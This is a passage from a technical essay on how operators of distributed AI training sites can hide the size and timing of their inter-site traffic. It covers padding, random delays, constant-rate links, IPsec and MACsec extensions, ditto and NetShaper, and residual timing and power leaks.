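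The CNN results show that size mattered too. The results for the two targets probably differ because 10-megabyte updates still looked like those of the CNNs in FLINT's training data, while 5-megabyte updates looked more like those of another family. The paper doesn't test this explanation or mention retraining the classifier on padded traffic, which a determined attacker would do.

The overall figure depends heavily on how many samples each case contributed. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 84 samples: 54 CNN samples at 10 megabytes, nine at 5 megabytes, and 21 RNN samples. If the four cases had counted equally, the success rate would have been about 71%. The 0% result is also uncertain because it comes from only nine samples. A classifier that was right 28% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all nine wrong. The table includes no Transformers, the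 family closest to today's large language models.

Operators of training sites should therefore not expect padding to hide the rhythm of training. The 79.8% figure doesn't apply to their sites, though, because it measures recognition of small models on three devices.

### Random delays

An operator could try to make the timing of the traffic less regular by waiting a random time before each exchange. Suppose the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 seconds. If the next step can't start until the exchange has finished, the average cycle grows from 10 seconds to 11, and the operator completes 9% fewer steps per day.

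An observer can remove most of the uncertainty added by the random delays by averaging over many cycles. The delays have a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds, on top of the 0.5 seconds of ordinary variation assumed in the earlier timing example. An hour contains about 327 of the longer cycles, and averaging them leaves an error of about 0.04 seconds, or 0.4% of the period. The delays slow the operator's training by more than this error.

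The delays might not slow training if the sites can keep computing during the exchange. Each burst would then vary around its scheduled time without delaying later bursts, and averaging would work even better. By the timetable formula, the random delays would add an error of only about 0.0003 seconds after 360 bursts.

Random delays can still hide small, isolated events. An observer could no longer distinguish a half-second stall from an ordinary delay, or time one burst precisely enough to match it with a dip in a site's power use. The delays don't change the number of bytes sent, so they don't make the estimate of the model's size any worse.

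### The price of a constant rate

A constant-rate link sends packets of fixed sizes at fixed times. It carries real data when any is waiting and dummy data otherwise, and the two look the same after encryption. An observer therefore sees no bursts to measure and can't detect failures, changes in batch size or the move to reinforcement learning from the traffic.

The rate determines the cost. In the example, a burst at the full 10 terabits per second lasts 0.64 seconds, which leaves 9.36 seconds for computing. Filling the link for the whole 10 seconds takes 12.5 terabytes, or about 15.6 times the real data. A lower rate needs less dummy data but makes the exchange take longer. If the sites can't compute during the exchange, the length of a cycle is

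cycle = 9.36 s + V / r

where V is the size of the exchange and r is the constant rate in bytes per second. The total sent per byte of real data is

1 + 9.36 s × r / V

At 2 terabits per second, the exchange takes 3.2 seconds and the cycle grows from 10 to 12.56 seconds, about 26% longer. The last column in the table below shows the opposite extreme, in which the sites can compute during the entire exchange and the cycle stays at 10 seconds.

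| Constant rate | Duration of exchange | Cycle without overlap | Bytes sent per real byte, without overlap | Bytes sent per real byte, with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Tb/s | 0.64 s | 10 s | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 5 Tb/s | 1.28 s | 10.6 s | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 2 Tb/s | 3.2 s | 12.6 s | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 Tb/s | 6.4 s | 15.8 s | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.64 Tb/s | 10 s | 19.4 s | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Plain data-parallel training would fall between the two extremes. The sites can send some gradients while they are still calculating others, but the next step has to wait for the last ones. At 2 terabits per second without overlap, the chips complete 20% fewer steps per day. For sites with 40,000 chips, this is like leaving more than 8,000 of them switched off.

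With local-update training, a constant-rate link needs much less bandwidth. If the sites exchange 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each every 1,000 seconds, each site sends 200 gigabytes per exchange, an average of 1.6 gigabits per second, compared with 640 before.

Suppose those 1,000 seconds consist of 100 steps of 10 seconds, and the operator sends the model in fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, with eight fragments of 25 gigabytes each. A constant rate of 4 gigabits per second delivers a fragment in 50 seconds, or five steps, which is the longest delay Douillard and colleagues advise. The link would send 2.5 bytes for each byte of real data, but use only 0.04% of the 10-terabit capacity. An operator that already uses local updates can therefore hide them with very little of its capacity. One that switched from data-parallel training only to hide its traffic would also have to accept any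 loss of model quality from the switch.

Douillard and colleagues have an untested idea, which is to send a steady stream of randomly chosen parameters. This would go further, because the real traffic would itself have a constant rate. The operator would still need to send dummy data whenever training paused.

### Who pays for dummy data

Dummy data costs money only if someone charges for it or the capacity has another use. An operator that leases a whole wavelength for a flat fee can fill the line at no extra charge.

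Metered services are different because many internet providers bill for the rate that a customer exceeds in only 5% of five-minute periods. The bursts in the example average 640 gigabits per second over five minutes, so filling the 10-terabit link would multiply the billed rate by 15.6. Some carriers charge a flat fee but sell more capacity than they have, because customers rarely use all of it at once. A customer that always used its full capacity would shift part of the cost to the carrier, which would presumably raise the price or forbid the practice.

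On fiber that the operator owns, the optical signal runs continuously anyway, so dummy data should add little to the electricity bill. The drawback is that it takes up capacity. According to *ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022), private long-distance networks usually run at well below 60% of capacity, but a few highly optimized ones come close to 100%. On those few, more than half of the traffic is background traffic.

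Backups and other copies that can wait fill gaps as well as dummy data does, provided that they go through the same encrypted constant-rate tunnel, so a busy network can keep its background traffic. But the operator can't exceed the constant rate when a transfer is urgent. For a training run, that limit probably matters more than the dummy bytes, because chips left waiting for data are expensive.

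Optical encryption such as FlexOsec avoids much of this overhead. But an operator that doesn't control the optical terminals, or doesn't trust everyone with access to the cables behind them, needs protection at a higher layer.

### Padding and dummy packets in IPsec

Kent's 2005 IPsec standard provides two building blocks, padding and dummy packets. In tunnel mode, the sending gateway can add extra bytes after the original packet and encrypt both together. The receiving gateway decrypts everything, reads the original packet's length field and discards the rest. This padding can be much longer than the cipher's own, but the gateways have to agree that both support it. The sender can also create dummy packets, which carry a special protocol number inside the encrypted part so that the receiver can recognize and discard them.

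The standard doesn't specify when to send dummy packets or how long to make the padding. If an operator turns on only the padding, the packets are all the same size, but an observer can still see every burst. Software such as strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program, offers this option. A constant rate requires adding a scheduler that sends packets at fixed intervals.

IP Traffic Flow Security, a 2023 extension of IPsec published as RFC 9347, specifies how to do this efficiently. Padding each packet separately wastes space, since an 800-byte packet in a 1,500-byte slot leaves almost half the slot empty. The extension instead treats the waiting packets as one long string of bytes:

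1. The sending gateway puts arriving packets in a queue.
2. At each tick, it takes enough bytes from the queue to fill one outer packet of fixed size, even if this cuts the last original packet in two.
3. If the queue runs out, it fills the remaining space with padding.
4. It writes down where the first new original packet begins, encrypts the contents and sends the outer packet.
5. The receiving gateway decrypts the outer packets, joins the pieces and removes the padding.

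Each direction has its own tunnel and can have its own rate. On a path with reserved capacity, the gateway can keep the rate fixed. On a shared path, it can use a second mode that lowers the rate when the network is congested. The reduction depends on congestion and not on the amount of real data, so an observer should learn nothing about training from it.

Available software may support only part of this. The version added to the Linux kernel in 2025 joins and splits packets as described, but sends them on demand instead of at a constant rate. It can hide the lengths of the original packets and save space, but a synchronization would still appear as a burst. An operator that wants protection from traffic analysis therefore has to check that its equipment supports sending at a constant rate, not just the packet format.

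Speed is the other difficulty. At 2 terabits per second, a gateway would have to send a 1,500-byte packet every 6 nanoseconds. With 9,000-byte packets, the interval would be 36 nanoseconds, still far too short for ordinary software. The operator would need special hardware or many parallel tunnels, all running constantly. At 4 gigabits per second, 1,500-byte packets are 3 microseconds apart, which is much easier to manage.

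### Privacy frames on Ethernet links

IEEE's 2023 amendment to MACsec does something similar one layer down. The sending device places an original frame, including its addresses, inside a new frame that carries only the addresses of the two protecting devices. The device then adds padding, and MACsec encrypts the contents.

The device can do this for each frame as it arrives, which hides lengths and addresses but leaves the timing almost unchanged. It can also open a privacy channel, the only option that hides bursts, which sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals and fills them with whole frames, pieces of frames or padding. If an operator enables the amendment with per-frame padding, the byte count will probably be nearly as informative as before.

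Like MACsec, the amendment protects one hop at a time, so anyone who controls an intermediate device that decrypts the frames can measure the bursts there. IPsec tunnels between the sites' gateways avoid this problem.

### Constant patterns at 100 gigabits

ditto, built by Meier and colleagues, showed that existing switches can keep up a constant pattern on a fast long-distance link. It runs on programmable switches, whose handling of packets an operator can rewrite, at the edge of each site. The machines behind them need no changes.

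The switch repeats a fixed pattern of packet sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. Each position in the pattern has two queues, one for real packets and one that the switch keeps full of dummy packets. An arriving packet joins the queue for the smallest size that fits it, so an 800-byte packet waits for the next 1,000-byte position and receives 200 bytes of padding. When a position comes up, the switch sends a real packet if one is waiting and a dummy packet if not. The switch at the other end removes the padding.

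Any fixed pattern hides the traffic equally well, so the operator can choose the one that needs the least padding. For a pattern of L sizes, ditto sorts the expected packets by length, divides them into L equal groups, and uses the largest size in each group. The researchers found that patterns of three to six sizes worked well for internet traffic, and that the padding needed hardly changed when they kept the same pattern for ten months.

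The researchers tested a 100-gigabit-per-second link. With recorded internet traffic, almost no real data was lost at loads up to 60 gigabits per second. The limit was 70 when packet sizes were evenly distributed and 90 when all packets were the same size. Training traffic is closest to the last case because its packets are mostly full. This suggests an overhead of about 10% of capacity, though the researchers didn't test training traffic.

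Bursts could be a bigger problem than packet sizes. In simulations of ideal hardware, 1 megabyte of buffer space was enough for loads of at least 90%. But a megabyte holds only 80 microseconds of traffic at 100 gigabits per second, while the exchange in the example lasts 0.64 seconds even on the full link. The switch cannot buffer such a burst, so it would drop packets unless the training machines sent no faster than the protected link can accept.

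ditto also uses up part of the switch. Ordinary switches skip a queue when it is empty, which would leave holes in the pattern. To prevent this, ditto sends each packet through the switch twice and gives up some ports to carry packets back to the start. Meier and colleagues estimate that a 64-port switch could protect around 20 long-distance links. At 100 gigabits each, one such switch per site could handle the 2-terabit stream in the example, and five could handle 10 terabits.

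To test security, the researchers tried to identify websites from the order of incoming and outgoing packets, using a neural network that does this well on unprotected traffic. The network did no better than guessing with up to nine candidate websites. They ran the test at 500 megabits per second so that they could record the traffic, and they argue that a higher speed wouldn't help the attacker.

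### Shaping traffic around what is public

A constant rate wastes bandwidth when real traffic is usually far below its peak, so researchers have looked for traffic patterns that use less. *Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2022) protects customers of a public cloud from neighbors who share the network. The cloud provider's system shapes a customer's traffic outside the customer's virtual machine, so that the shape doesn't depend on secrets. According to the 2019 preprint, *Pacer* still lets traffic vary with information that is already public, which avoids sending at the peak rate all the time.

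In a later comparison, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, reproduced this approach for a website and a video service. They padded every page to the size of the largest, 147 kilobytes, and every video segment to the size of the largest segment at the same position in any video. Two neural networks trying to tell 40 videos apart were then each right 2.5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. However, the shaping started only when a client sent a request, so the timing of requests stayed visible.

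A training operator could apply the same principle by deciding which facts are public. If everyone knows that two sites are training a model, the operator could let observers see regular exchanges but hide their true size and timing, for example by sending exactly 1,024 gigabytes every 12 seconds, whatever the model does. In the 800-gigabyte example, this would increase the data sent per exchange by 28% and slow training by 20%. An observer could tell that something was running but would not see failures or changes in batch size, as long as dummy exchanges continued through every pause.

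This fixed rhythm would fail when a step took longer than 12 seconds. The operator would have to send a dummy exchange in that slot and hold the real one until the next. To avoid this, the operator would need to choose a rhythm slow enough for later stages of training, or switch to a slower one partway through and reveal that something had changed.

### Noise instead of a fixed shape

Sabzi and colleagues' own system uses differential privacy, a method first developed for databases. It adds random noise so that two similar inputs produce any given result with nearly the same probability. The parameter ε limits the difference between these probabilities to a factor of e^ε, except for a small failure probability δ. At ε = 1 this factor is 2.7. At ε = 200 it has 87 digits, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy.

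NetShaper runs on a separate machine at the edge of each network. At regular intervals, it measures how many bytes are waiting, adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution and sends that many bytes. If the noise is positive, it may need dummy bytes. If the noise is negative, some real bytes wait for the next interval, and NetShaper discards any that wait longer than a preset time. The noise has a standard deviation of

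σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the largest difference in traffic that the operator wants to hide. Sabzi and colleagues also had to make dummy data behave like real data. The protocol they built on, QUIC, has its own padding, but receivers don't acknowledge packets that contain only that padding. An observer could have used the missing acknowledgments to pick out the dummy data, so the researchers send it in the same kind of frames as real data.

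On 10-gigabit links, the system reached about 88% of the line rate, which is good for a small machine. Small web responses took an average of 30 milliseconds with 10-millisecond intervals and 77 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals. Video segments still arrived well within their five-second playing time.

In the NetShaper paper's comparison, NetShaper's bandwidth overhead was three orders of magnitude lower than that of a constant rate, but the constant rate was high enough for 1,000 simultaneous clients, most of whom were absent. Two training sites are equivalent to a single, very large client. In the 800-gigabyte example, filling the link sends 15.6 times the real data, so no other method could reduce the total by more than that factor. Noise also adds the least overhead per user when many users share it. NetShaper needed 11 simultaneous video streams, or more than 40 web connections,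 to have a lower overhead than Pacer.

The larger problem is repetition, because an observer can average out noise that is drawn separately for each exchange. Suppose an operator wants to hide the difference between models with 400 and 440 billion parameters, which is 80 gigabytes per exchange at 16 bits per parameter. With ε = 1 and δ set to one in a million, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 424 gigabytes, more than half the real size of an exchange. Averaging the 8,640 exchanges of one day would reduce the noise to about 5 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the real size.

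The formal guarantee therefore weakens over time. At the researchers' example settings, ε is 8.9 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour-long one. Even if ε then grew only with the square root of time, it would pass 1,400 during a 60-day training run.

Sabzi and colleagues found that much weaker noise was enough in practice. Their best classifier identified almost every unprotected video but failed against shaped traffic for values of ε up to about 1,000. But each example was only a five-minute recording. A training run repeats nearly the same exchange for months, which gives an observer far more data to average. Averaging doesn't help against a fixed shape, because the bursts are identical.

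### Leaks in the timing of dummy packets

A constant-rate system can leak information if handling real packets disturbs its timer. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2003 with gateways that sent padded traffic at fixed intervals. Real packets arriving at a gateway slightly delayed its timer, so the gaps between outgoing packets varied more when there was more real traffic. An attacker could distinguish a low rate of real traffic from a high one from the spread of the gaps, but not from their average. Sending at random intervals hid the disturbance much better.

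Meier and colleagues looked for the same effect in their switches, at loads from 0 to 100 gigabits per second. The distributions of the gaps largely overlapped. An attacker whose equipment measures time to within 3.2 nanoseconds couldn't have told apart 92% to 97% of the gaps.

This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an observer can average many gaps. A full 100-gigabit link carries more than 8 million 1,500-byte packets per second. If measurement errors are independent, averaging one second of gaps can reveal a shift almost 3,000 times smaller than the error on a single gap. An operator could test its own link by recording the protected traffic with training on and off, and checking whether any statistic of the gaps distinguishes the recordings. The test should last at least several hours, because an observer could record for that long.

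NetShaper reduces this risk by doing the work that depends on real data within a fixed time. The machine prepares each transmission, then waits until the full time has passed before handing it to another processor core for sending. The researchers set the time limits from measurements and acknowledge that an unusually slow round could exceed them on an ordinary computer.

### When the protection stops

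A fault in the padding equipment that lasts only seconds can reveal what the padding has hidden for months. In the example, bursts of the same size occur every 10 seconds. If the dummy data stopped for 30 seconds while training continued, an observer would see about three full bursts, enough to measure both their size and the interval between them.

The operator has to choose in advance what happens after a fault. If the equipment lets real traffic through unprotected, training continues but an observer can see the traffic's pattern. If it blocks the traffic, the pattern stays hidden but thousands of chips wait. Meier and colleagues designed ditto to drop packets instead of breaking the pattern, but this doesn't help if the switch itself fails or an attacker gains control of it. Upgrades and key changes need the same care, since an engineer might briefly turn off the dummy traffic to make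 room for a test.

Someone inside the network can also measure the load without seeing any bursts. Meier and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a machine at each site and sends test packets between them. If the packets arrive late or disappear, other real traffic must be using the same positions in the pattern. Few people should have access to such machines on a link dedicated to training, but on a shared company network the attacker could use any compromised server.

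### What the rate itself reveals

The constant rate sets an upper limit on the real traffic. At 2 terabits per second, a site that synchronizes every 10 seconds can send at most 2.5 terabytes per exchange. An observer who knew the interval could conclude that the model had at most 1.25 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 5 trillion at 4 bits. An observer who didn't know it could infer little about the model's size, because a site that synchronized every 1,000 seconds could send 100 times as much per exchange.

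If the operator saves money by fitting the rate closely to each run, an observer could treat the rate as an estimate of the real average rather than only a limit on it. The operator can avoid this by basing the rate on the capacity of the line it has bought and keeping it across several runs. If the rate has to change occasionally, the operator can pick from a short list. A choice among four rates reveals at most two bits each time, though the timing of the change may reveal more if it coincides with the start of a run.

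When connected links use different padding patterns, they can limit traffic more together than either does alone. Meier and colleagues give an extreme example with two 100-gigabit links in a row. The first sends only 1,500-byte packets, about 8 million per second, and the second sends only 64-byte packets. Because ditto can't split or join packets, traffic that crosses both links can't exceed 8 million 64-byte packets per second, or about 4 gigabits per second. Using the same pattern on both links removes the problem.

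### Channels outside the link

Padding a link does not change the sites' electricity use, which can still reveal stops and restarts unless the operator also smooths the power draw. Chip purchases, permits for new buildings and technical reports would also remain as sources of information.

Security rules against model theft may not cover traffic patterns. An observer who learns the parameter count does not obtain the parameters themselves, and dummy data would not stop an intruder from copying the model. An operator therefore has to decide separately whether the size and schedule of a run need protection, and for how long. If it plans to publish the parameter count when it releases the model, it needs to hide the traffic only until then.
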